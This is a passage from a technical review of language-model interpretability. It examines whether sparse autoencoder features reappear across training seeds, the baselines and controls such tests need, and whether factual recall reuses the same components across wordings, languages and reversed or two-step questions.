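An overall rate of 30% doesn't tell us whether a particular feature is one of the reliable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. They took one as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95 by the best-match rule. If a feature's true probability of reappearing in a new run is p, the number of runs X in which it reappears follows a binomial distribution, and the estimate is simply

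p̂ = X / N

where N = 95. A feature found in 93 of the other runs scores 93/95 = 0.98, and one found in 3 scores 0.03. The standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), is below 0.02 in both cases. With only two other runs, a feature that returns half the time would appear in both of them a quarter of the time, and would then look perfectly stable.

These scores determine how much we can learn from a missing feature. Suppose that further training was equally likely to remove a feature or keep it, and that a new SAE finds surviving features as reliably as before. If the feature is missing from the new SAE, the probability that the model lost it is 1/(2 − p). This is 98% for the feature with p = 0.98. For the one with p = 0.03 it is 51%, barely above the initial 50%, because the SAE would almost certainly have missed the feature even if the model had kept it.

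The average score was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it scores at least 0.95 and unstable if it scores at most 0.05. About half the features were stable (45% in one of their tables, 52% in another) and 8–10% were unstable. Training the SAEs for longer reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

The share of unstable features varies widely between models and layers. With the same dictionary size, 22% of features were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 but 3% at layer 10. In Gemma-2 2B, the share was between 0.5% and 4%. A seed baseline from one layer is therefore a poor guide to another layer, so each persistence test needs its own baseline.

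### Do the unstable features matter?

The unstable features mostly tracked spelling. A language model wrote a description of what activates each feature, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable feature activated on words beginning with "Tor", while a typical stable one activated on reflexive pronouns. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy using only these descriptions.

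To test how much stable and unstable features contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of each. They then measured how well the SAE still rebuilt GPT-2's activations, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token when the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones. Unstable features fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%, so the test removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than offsets the difference in firing rate. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures.

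This result holds on average, but not for the features that most affect the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In five of their ten models, only 5–11% of the 50 top-ranked features matched under another seed, compared with 47–63% of all features.

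They trace this to a single direction in the residual stream that carries up to 99.9% of the variation in activity. It comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few tokens. Call the direction v, and let u be any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can represent v with one feature, or with two features that point along v + u and v − u, since the u parts cancel:

v = ½(v + u) + ½(v − u)

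Both versions rebuild v exactly, and a TopK SAE's training objective doesn't favor either. Training with another seed may produce a different perpendicular direction u′. If u and u′ are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between v + u and v + u′ is only 0.5, so the features fail to match even though both SAEs have captured v. These features look important partly because removing one leaves the other's u part uncancelled.

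Penalising total activity favours the single feature because its activation is 1, while the pair's activations add up to √2. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that matched rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training raised this share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

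The two findings are compatible, because the features that split the dominant direction among themselves make up only about 1% of a dictionary and hardly affect a random sample. But a researcher who picks the most important features first and then checks whether they reappear after retraining would be picking mainly from that 1%. Ordinary instability also remains after the repair, when between 44% and 68% of all features matched.

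### Different features in a shared subspace

Individual features may differ between seeds while the region they occupy stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by collecting the decoder vectors of the unstable features in one SAE and finding the r main directions along which they vary. They then measured how much of another SAE's unstable features lay within those directions:

share = ‖PₐXₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²

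The columns of Xₛ are the unstable decoder vectors from seed s, and Pₐ projects them onto the r directions found from seed a. The directions from one seed described the other seed's features almost as well as that seed's own directions did.

A simulation shows how this can happen. The researchers built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the eighty nearly every time. The twenty had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, though the SAEs recovered the plane itself at well above chance. Many sets of directions can describe activity in the same plane, and each run found a different set.

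In GPT-2 the shared region is much larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features spread over about 60% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones. A random subspace of that size would already contain about 60% of any vector's squared length, so a large overlap alone would be weak evidence for a shared subspace. The evidence comes from the close agreement between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues also point out that the simulation shows one way instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

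### Predicting and improving stability

Training 96 SAEs takes too much compute for most projects. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stability in a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M, labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs, and tried to predict the labels from six simple statistics. They measured success as the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one, so 0.5 is guessing. Firing frequency alone gave 0.61, and all six statistics together gave 0.87.

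The best single predictor of a feature's stability, at 0.82, was its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although the researchers had expected crowding to leave an SAE more freedom in placing them.

A feature in a crowded region might have a match within 46 degrees only because it has more candidates nearby. To test this, the matched features were compared by when they fired. The median correlation between a feature's activity and its match's was 0.90, while the median correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. So at least in these SAEs, the matched features mostly responded to the same tokens as well as pointing in similar directions.

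The predictor also worked on larger Pythia models, but less well on GPT-2. It can help a researcher choose which features to follow, but someone still has to train several seeds to get the labels it learns from.

Several groups have tried to make the dictionaries themselves more repeatable:

- Lowering k, the number of features allowed to be active at once, raises stability at some cost in reconstruction. In the Pythia-70M experiments, 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256, where most features had stopped firing altogether.
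- Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, force the product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to equal one. This ties together two directions that ordinary training lets drift apart, and it improved the similarity between seeds.
- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed duplicates, and started a new SAE from those that had reappeared most often. After brief further training it rebuilt activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features.

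### Good reconstruction comes before repeatable features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE's reconstruction of the activations can appear to stop improving long before its features stop changing. Reconstruction quality can be measured from a single run, but it is therefore not enough to judge an SAE by. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B and a 16,000-feature BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens rather than for each token.

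| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder choose the same partner | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it by 25 million. The strict match rate rose thirteenfold between 5 and 50 million tokens and was still rising.

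The middle column shows that a feature can have a counterpart without closely resembling it. At 5 million tokens, two-thirds of the features had an agreed partner, but the average cosine similarity between matched decoder vectors was only 0.45. In one weakly matched pair from another SAE, the small-data feature responded to the word "average" and its partner responded to mathematical formatting.

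The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan describe makes reconstruction scores even less informative. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside that direction.

### What the baseline does to a study of pruning

Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, asked which features this destroys. They pruned three small language models by up to 60%, trained new SAEs on the pruned models, and compared the dictionaries by the mutual-nearest-neighbour rule. They found matches for 50–80% of the original features after light pruning and describe the rest as destroyed.

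As a seed baseline, they also compared two SAEs that were trained on the same model and differed only in their seed. Between 1.1% and 3.9% of the features matched, so changing the seed eliminated far more features than removing 30% of the model's weights did.

Borobia and colleagues found that features survived pruning at 18 to 29 times the rate at which they recurred between seeds, and they take this gap to confirm that they were measuring real effects of pruning. But if an SAE trained with a new seed finds only 3% of the same features on the unchanged model, it is hard to see how a new SAE could find 70% of them on the pruned model, unless the two SAEs had something else in common.

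The likely explanation is that both SAEs started from the same random directions. The study uses seed 0 as its reference for comparisons between the original and pruned models. If both SAEs were initialized with that seed, a feature that hardly moved during training would match its counterpart regardless of what the model had learned. This could also explain why rare features survived pruning better than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% of its weights removed, 76% of the rarest features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent. A feature that seldom fires receives few updates, so it would tend to stay near its starting direction in both SAEs. The experiments neither test this explanation nor rule it out.

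Shared starting points have probably inflated other results. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect that an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers depended on that shared seed. Brzozowski and Chung make a similar criticism of archetypal SAEs, a design that ties features to examples in the data and that seemed unusually stable. The data-budget experiments may have the same problem. Of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list as examples, two have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random numbers.

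Pruning may well have changed these models' representations. Match rates fell steadily as the researchers removed more weights, and fell further with the cruder of the two pruning methods. But this is evidence about the features as a whole. To say that pruning destroyed a particular feature, we would need to know that a new SAE would have found it without pruning. With a baseline of about 3% and even prior odds, the formula given earlier gives a 51% probability that a missing feature is really gone.

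A better design would be to train several SAEs with different seeds on each version of the model, then check whether features match less often between SAEs trained on different versions than between SAEs trained on the same version. This works only if the same-version match rate is high enough for a drop to be detectable. The alternatives are to apply one frozen dictionary to both versions, or to train a crosscoder on both at once.

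### Why the published rates disagree

The rates in these studies run from under 4% to about 75%:

| Study | Model | Features | Training tokens | Rule | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borobia and colleagues | Three models of 1–2B parameters | 9,216–18,432 | 1.5 million | Mutual nearest neighbour | 1.1–3.9% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion | Hungarian, encoder and decoder | 42% |
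| Delisle and Tan | Five models, 124M–7B | 3,072–16,384 | 5 million | Best match | 47–63% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 1 billion | Best match in both other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 1 billion | Best match | 75% |

Some of the difference comes from how the studies count matches. A feature is less likely to match in both of two other runs than in one. If every feature had an independent 80% chance of matching in each run, only 64% would match in both. Also requiring the encoders to agree, or the match to be mutual, can lower the rate but not raise it. But the choice between best match and Hungarian assignment hardly matters in practice. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same shared fraction either way, and in the GPT-2 experiments the two rules selected nearly identical sets of features.

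The Gemma-2-2B experiments suggest that the amount of data also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Delisle and Tan used only 5 million tokens and still matched about half their features. Their dictionaries were smaller relative to the model than those in the pruning study, and their learning rate was six times higher, so their features could move further from their random starting points. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time to find out which matters most.

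The effect of dictionary size isn't consistent either. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared fewer features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

In the experiments on Pythia-160M, Pythia-70M and GPT-2, every SAE also saw the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes the features easier to match. Two laboratories working independently would probably find fewer matching features than these figures suggest.

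### Controls with random networks and random directions

A feature that looks meaningful may not reflect anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs for trained models on reconstruction and on how well a language model could describe their features. Even a random network passes on some of the structure of its input text, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to a particular word without the network having learned anything.

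Repeatability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than convincing feature descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but many of the remaining features still had convincing descriptions. A random network is therefore a useful control for any claim that a feature reflects what a model has learned.

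Other controls test the matching rule. Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserves the angles between its features but destroys their relation to the other dictionary. After the rotation, no feature reached a match score of 0.7, so the original matches weren't a by-product of how densely the features were packed.

A stricter check is whether matched features have the same effect on the model's output. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed one SAE's feature from a vision model, separately did the same with its Hungarian match from another SAE, and compared how the output changed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pairs passed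 when Li shuffled the matches or matched features to an SAE whose decoder directions had stayed random.

Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs above 0.7 failed. In the middle layer of one model, 208 of 512 did. Li's formula for the difference between two features' contributions at the layer where they act shows why:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ measures how closely the features' activity agrees across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two features fire identically (ρ = 1, r = 1) but have a cosine of 0.7, the error is 0.6, far above the limit of 0.25. They would need a cosine of at least 0.875 to pass. The usual threshold is therefore too low to show that one feature can replace another, though it can show that the two are related.

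### False features or several valid descriptions?

Researchers disagree about what the instability means. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but that we shouldn't treat its dictionary as a list of the features the model uses. The training problem has many solutions of similar quality, and the seed determines which one an SAE reaches.

Song and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. They rely on a theorem about sparse descriptions, which guarantees that two SAEs have the same features, apart from order and scale, under three conditions. No two different combinations of k features can produce the same activation, each SAE must rebuild every activation exactly with k features, and the data must contain enough different combinations. In a simulation with 16 known features, 3 active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with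 an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

For n features, the theorem requires k × C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. That is 940,800 examples for the simulation, whose SAEs succeeded with 50,000. For a dictionary of 16,384 features with k = 64, the number has more than 360 digits. SAEs can evidently succeed with fewer examples, but the theorem then doesn't guarantee that they will. The theorem also assumes that SAEs rebuild activations exactly, which real ones don't. TopK SAEs were more repeatable than standard ones in the simulation, but several studies found the opposite on real language models.

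A third view is that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different but equally good descriptions of the same thing, like two sets of axes for one plane. The shared subspaces in GPT-2 support this. *PhysSAE* (2026) takes the same view of networks trained to solve physics equations, where features matched across seeds with an average cosine of only about 0.35. But a low cosine isn't enough to support this view, because SAEs that failed to learn would also produce one. Supporting it also requires evidence that the different features span the same subspace or reconstruct the activations equally well.

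Why a feature is unstable affects what we can test. Whatever the reason, we learn almost nothing when it is missing from a new dictionary. If the feature belonged to one of several valid descriptions, the model still represents the subspace it came from, and a researcher can test whether that subspace survives further training. If the feature was an accident of SAE training, it never corresponded to anything in the model that a researcher could track.

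## Testing whether recalling a fact engages the same components

The simplest persistence claim to test is about one model with fixed weights. Suppose the model completes both "Beats Music is owned by" and "The company that owns Beats Music is" with "Apple". It may use different components for each wording. To find out, researchers locate the components that matter for one wording and check whether they also matter for the other.

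### How a transformer recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced about 1,200 correct answers through each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In their account, when the model reads a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", MLPs in the early and middle layers add many of the subject's attributes to the residual stream at the subject's last token ("Music"). Information about the relation, here ownership, reaches the prompt's last token ("by"). In later layers, attention at "by" uses the relation to select the right attribute from "Music".

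To check the first step, they turned the residual stream at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary words. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 were words found in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. They then stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words at earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. The zeroing and blocking experiments intervene on the model, whereas the word rankings only show what a decoder can find.

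Each attention layer adds up the outputs of several heads that work in parallel. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some heads bring up attributes of the subject regardless of the question, others respond to the relation without favouring the right answer, and some combine the two. Two questions about the same athlete will therefore share components even if they ask for different facts.

### Knowledge neurons, causal tracing and editing

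In 2022, Dai and colleagues looked for the individual MLP neurons behind particular facts and called them knowledge neurons. Their scoring method, integrated gradients, raises a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value a and adds up how strongly the answer's probability P responds along the way:

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

Here P′ is the rate at which P changes with the neuron's activation. Dai and colleagues scored neurons on several paraphrases of each fact and kept the ones that recurred. Because they selected neurons for recurring across those paraphrases, the recurrence can't be evidence that different wordings share neurons. A fair test needs wordings that were not used in the selection.

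Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in the same year. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, describe the procedure. Researchers run a prompt normally, run it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, and then repeat the noisy run while restoring one internal state from the normal run. The state's indirect effect is

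P(answer, restored) − P(answer, noisy)

If the noise lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring a state raises it to 0.6, that state's effect is 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found large effects at two sites, an early one in the MLPs at the subject's last token and a late one in the attention layers at the end of the prompt.

Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing a fact could succeed even in layers where tracing found little effect, and that tracing results barely predicted which layer was best to edit. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) likewise caution in *From Observation to Intervention*, a comparison of memory in brains and language models, that a strong causal effect may reveal an important step in a distributed process rather than the place where a fact is stored. So if one component matters for two wordings of a fact, that is evidence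 of a shared retrieval route, but the fact itself may be stored elsewhere.

### How much overlap to expect

Researchers often measure overlap by dividing the number of components in both sets by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 neurons with 60 in common score 60/140, or 43%. As with engram cells, the score needs a chance baseline. It also needs a ceiling, the overlap between two estimates of the same set, because these will rarely agree completely.

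*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides both, though for prompts that ask a model to rate text rather than recall facts. It traced circuits, meaning the components and connections that matter for a task. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the 200 most important connections before and after rewording the instruction overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits traced from two halves of the original data overlapped by 65–70%, and random ones by less than 5%. Rewording therefore changed the circuit about as little as using a different sample of examples did.

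Circuits for single questions vary more. For a task that requires a model to keep track of names, *Query Circuits* (2025) traced circuits from one question, its paraphrases and the task as a whole, keeping 500 connections in each. Only 66 connections appeared in every circuit. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the original question's, so tracing that question alone would have missed them.

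These overlaps are correlational evidence, even when researchers used interventions to find each set of components. To show that recall depends on the same components under both wordings, researchers have to remove or replace the components found with one wording and measure how recall changes with the other.

### Different wordings and names

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught Pythia-410M, a small model, invented capitals using only sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." The model could then complete "The capital of X is" correctly almost every time, but it never correctly completed the list item "- Capital of X:".

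The cause was the residual stream at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state. Replacing the list prompt's context state with the sentence prompt's raised accuracy on the list prompt from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement cut accuracy on the sentence prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%. A random state of the same size did not restore any accuracy.

A replacement state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), and so did one from a prompt about currencies (94.6%), so the replacement was not just supplying the answer. The stored capital must therefore have been available with the list prompt, and only the state needed to retrieve it was missing. This intervention is evidence that two wordings can draw on the same stored fact, even when only one normally retrieves it. The evidence comes mostly from invented facts in small models, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B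 the list prompt already worked 60% of the time without a replacement state.

Changing the subject's name is a different test. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one person or place. They ranked neurons by

(average activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

after adjusting for each neuron's usual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the sign of the top neuron's activation, often with extra strength, selectively damaged recall for 131 of 200 entities. They also replaced the entity's name with "X", gave that position an average entity's activations, and activated the matching neuron. On 109 questions that the model could normally answer, a correct answer appeared among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. With another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%. They chose the strength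 separately for each entity, which probably flatters the result, and causal effects were weaker in the other six models.

The evidence that the same neuron serves different names is weaker. Yona and colleagues repeated the search with misspellings of "Barack Obama", variants of "FBI" and translations of "Paris", and mostly found the same neuron each time. This evidence is correlational and comes from single examples. The ranking also very strongly favours neurons whose activation varies little between prompts, and they report using only two prompts per entity. A neuron with adjusted activations of 5.00 and 5.01 would score about 5,000, while one with 20 and 22 would score 441.

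Their full list also gives a reason to doubt that these neurons always represent an identity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The method measures activity at the last token of the name, so in these cases the neuron may be responding to a shared word. The translations of Paris are evidence against that explanation in general, but a convincing test would be to suppress the neuron found with one name and then ask the model about the same entity using another name.

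The term "grandmother cells" in the title comes from neuroscience, where it means neurons that each respond to one particular person or thing. Salehjahromi and colleagues describe recordings of human neurons that respond to one concept across different pictures, and of neurons that become active again before a person reports a memory. Researchers have rarely been able to manipulate those same neurons, so the human evidence is mostly correlational. Language models give researchers more control, which Salehjahromi and colleagues see as an advantage in experimental access rather than in memory, because a model has no lived episodes to remember.

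### Does recall depend on the conditions of learning?

In human memory research, the encoding specificity principle holds that a cue aids recall to the extent that it overlaps with what a person encoded during learning. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to attention in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*. Each token produces a query that specifies what to look for, a key that other tokens' queries are matched against, and a value that contains the information passed on after a match. They propose that queries carry the retrieval cues, keys index the memories and values hold the content.

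To test this, they paired prompts that had the same length but different answers, and replaced one prompt's keys or values with the other's:

| Replaced | Result |
|---|---|
| Values | The model gave the other prompt's answer in about 50–90% of cases, depending on the model |
| Keys | Accuracy on the original answer was only about 30–40%, but the model did not switch to the other answer |
| Both | The model always gave the other prompt's answer |

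Dinh and colleagues compare the failure with changed keys to forgetting, since the content is still available but the match fails. These experiments do intervene on the model, but keys and values are activations that it computes from the current prompt. Replacing both changes everything attention can read, so the last result is almost inevitable and doesn't show that attention stores long-term memories.

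Dinh and colleagues also chose books that the models could partly recite, and set the keys of distinctive words, such as "dormouse" in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, to zero in selected attention heads. This generally impaired recitation more than zeroing the keys of random words, though the two Llama 2 models showed almost no difference. The result supports the idea that distinctive words act as cues. But the principle is about the match between learning and recall, and they measured only recall.

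Jang and colleagues come closer to testing the principle. They shifted Pythia-410M's context state towards the state that a different form of request produces while the model learned new capitals from ordinary sentences, then removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to compute the shift, was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after a random shift. The training sentences were identical in all three cases, so the state during learning must have affected which prompts could later retrieve the fact.

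### The same fact in different languages

Translation changes nearly every token while keeping the fact, so it is a harder test than paraphrase. Causal tracing gives similar maps across languages. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) found strong early effects at the subject's last token in all six languages it examined. Fierro and colleagues found these early effects in two of three multilingual models, but not in the third, XGLM, even in English. Similar maps show that recall happens at similar places in each language, but not that it uses the same neurons or directions there.

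Fierro and colleagues tested this more directly with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They took the state at the last token of an English prompt, such as "France's capital is", and inserted it at the same layer into a prompt in another language, such as "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is). When they did this at certain layers, the model tended to answer "Berlin". It took the relation and the output language from the English state and the subject from the Spanish prompt. This is good causal evidence that the two languages represent subjects in compatible ways, since a request from one can be applied to a subject from the other.

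Fierro and colleagues then kept the subject and changed the relation, for example by inserting the state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt about France's official language. In XGLM and EuroLLM, inserting the state at the middle layers often produced "París", the Spanish name for the capital. At that depth, the English state already specified the relation but not the language of the answer. They conclude that subjects and relations are largely shared between languages, while the final extraction is language-specific. They used only facts that the models answered correctly, so the results may not apply to facts that a model answers correctly in one language but not in another.

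von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, measured how far two languages share knowledge neurons for individual facts. They trained models with a billion parameters on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. For each fact that a model knew in both of its languages, they found the top 100 neurons separately in each language, switched off one set at a time, and measured the damage to the answer in one of the languages. Their transfer rate is

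(d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

where d is the damage from switching off the fact's neurons and b is the damage from switching off another fact's. "Cross" means that they found the neurons in the other language, and "own" that they found them in the language of the test.

Subtracting the effect of a different fact's neurons matters a great deal. Switching off 100 random neurons barely affected the answer, but switching off another fact's neurons lowered the answer's log-probability by 3 to 7, and a drop of 3 makes an answer about 20 times less likely. If random neurons were the baseline, most of what looks like shared memory for a fact could be the effect of neurons used for answering questions in general. Suppose the own-language neurons cause a drop of 10, the other language's neurons cause 8, and a different fact's neurons cause 6 in either case. The raw ratio is 80%, but the transfer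 rate is (8 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 50%.

Transfer rates ranged from 0.10 for Arabic to 0.61 for German, and were consistently higher for languages that share an alphabet with English. They also depended on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. With a vocabulary built for 419 languages, the rate was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With one built for only the two languages in use, French rose to 0.56 and Arabic to 0.33. But a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the other language's neurons matter more. For German, the rate rose only because the damage from the own-language neurons fell faster than the damage from the other language's neurons.

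*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studies much larger models. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Bandarkar and colleagues asked the same questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that the model used more in languages where it answered correctly than in those where it failed. For each question, they switched off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts. The table shows how often previously correct answers became wrong.

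| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The small set of experts clearly matters for the particular question in many languages. With these experts switched off, GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer 18% of the questions in any language. But Bandarkar and colleagues tested the experts in the same languages they had used to find them. A stronger test of sharing would find the experts using half the languages and switch them off in the other half.

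They also tried English paraphrases on one of their datasets. Using paraphrases broke 34.5% and 18.2% of correct answers in the two models, compared with 50.1% and 34.5% using translations. But there were only 11 wordings against 31 languages, and the model's success varied less between wordings than between languages. This gave the method less information, so the lower percentages don't show that paraphrases share fewer experts than translations do.

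Switching off experts made some wrong answers right, which Bandarkar and colleagues take as a sign that the model can reach a fact by several routes. If an answer stays correct after ablation, the model may therefore have originally used the missing experts and then relied on others. The researchers also briefly tried making the model use the chosen experts more, but this didn't help it answer.

### Reversed and two-step questions

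A reversed question gives the answer and asks for the subject, as in "Paris is the capital of". Models that learn a fact in one direction often can't answer in the other, a failure called the reversal curse. The mechanism that Geva and colleagues describe, in which a model adds a subject's attributes to its representation of that subject, may explain why. The subject is France in the forward question but Paris in the reversed one, and learning that France has Paris as its capital need not add France to the attributes of Paris.

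A test of reuse has to start from facts that the model can recall in both directions. A researcher could switch off the neurons found with the forward question and measure how much worse the model answers the reverse one. Other facts about France and Paris should serve as the control, because switching off a neuron that responds to France would impair recall in both directions, along with recall of every other fact about the country.

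Two-step questions test whether a fact can serve as an intermediate step. To give the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, although the prompt never mentions Texas. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers found features for Texas active inside Claude 3.5 Haiku on this question. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model used the Texas features to reach its answer. To show that it also reuses the components that complete the simpler prompt "The capital of Texas is", researchers would have to identify those components on that prompt, then remove them while the model answers the two-step question.

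### Recalling a fact or reading it in the prompt

A model can also answer correctly without recalling anything, if the prompt contains the answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes attention heads that copy an answer from the text after middle layers have processed the question. It also reports that recalling memorised idioms depends heavily on MLPs in the early layers. Copying and recall therefore use at least some different components, even when the output is the same word.

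But some components may serve both recall and copying. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examined two heads in GPT-2 small that move a country's name to the end of the prompt. One of them, head 8 in layer 9, also turns some country names into their capitals. The evidence comes from where the heads attend and what their weights do to the name, so it is suggestive but doesn't test whether recall and copying need the same head. If they do, we couldn't tell from that head's activity whether the model was recalling or copying.

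Researchers often separate memory from context by putting a false answer in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) did this with 31 models and decoded the residual stream at each layer to see which answer it favoured. The preference became readable mainly in the late layers. This result is correlational and doesn't show where the two routes meet, since the model may settle the conflict earlier in a form the decoder can't detect. Changing only the phrasing of the question could also shift the probability of the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points.

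In tests of reuse, an answer to a paraphrased prompt counts as recall only if the prompt doesn't reveal it. When the answer appears in the text, researchers can block attention from the end of the prompt to that passage, as Geva and colleagues did with the tokens that name a fact's subject. If the model still answers correctly, it can probably supply the answer from its weights, although information from the passage may have reached other tokens in earlier layers.

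### Representing a concept on instruction

The concept of an aquarium may be active in a model because it is reading about aquariums, or because someone has told it to think about them while it does something else. Anthropic compared these cases in introspection experiments published in October 2025. To find a direction for each concept, the researchers recorded Claude's activations when a prompt asked about the corresponding word and subtracted the average for other words. They then asked the model to write out an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely its activations matched the aquarium direction as it wrote.

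The match was stronger when they told the model to think about the word than when they told it not to. This comparison matters because "aquariums" appears in both prompts, so attention could carry it forward in either case. Even when they told the model not to think about the word, the match was stronger than for an unrelated word. In the more recent models, the signal faded by the last layers, so the concept could be present in the middle of the network without affecting the written sentence.

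A direction taken from one situation reappears in another, which is correlational evidence for a shared representation. It doesn't establish that the same heads or neurons produce the activity in both cases. The researchers also added a concept's direction to the activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. At the most effective settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, which shows that the added activity can influence what the model reports. To test for shared components, researchers would need to find the components that produce the concept when the model reads about it, switch them off, and check whether telling the model to think about the concept still activates it.

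## Testing whether a feature keeps its meaning across a context

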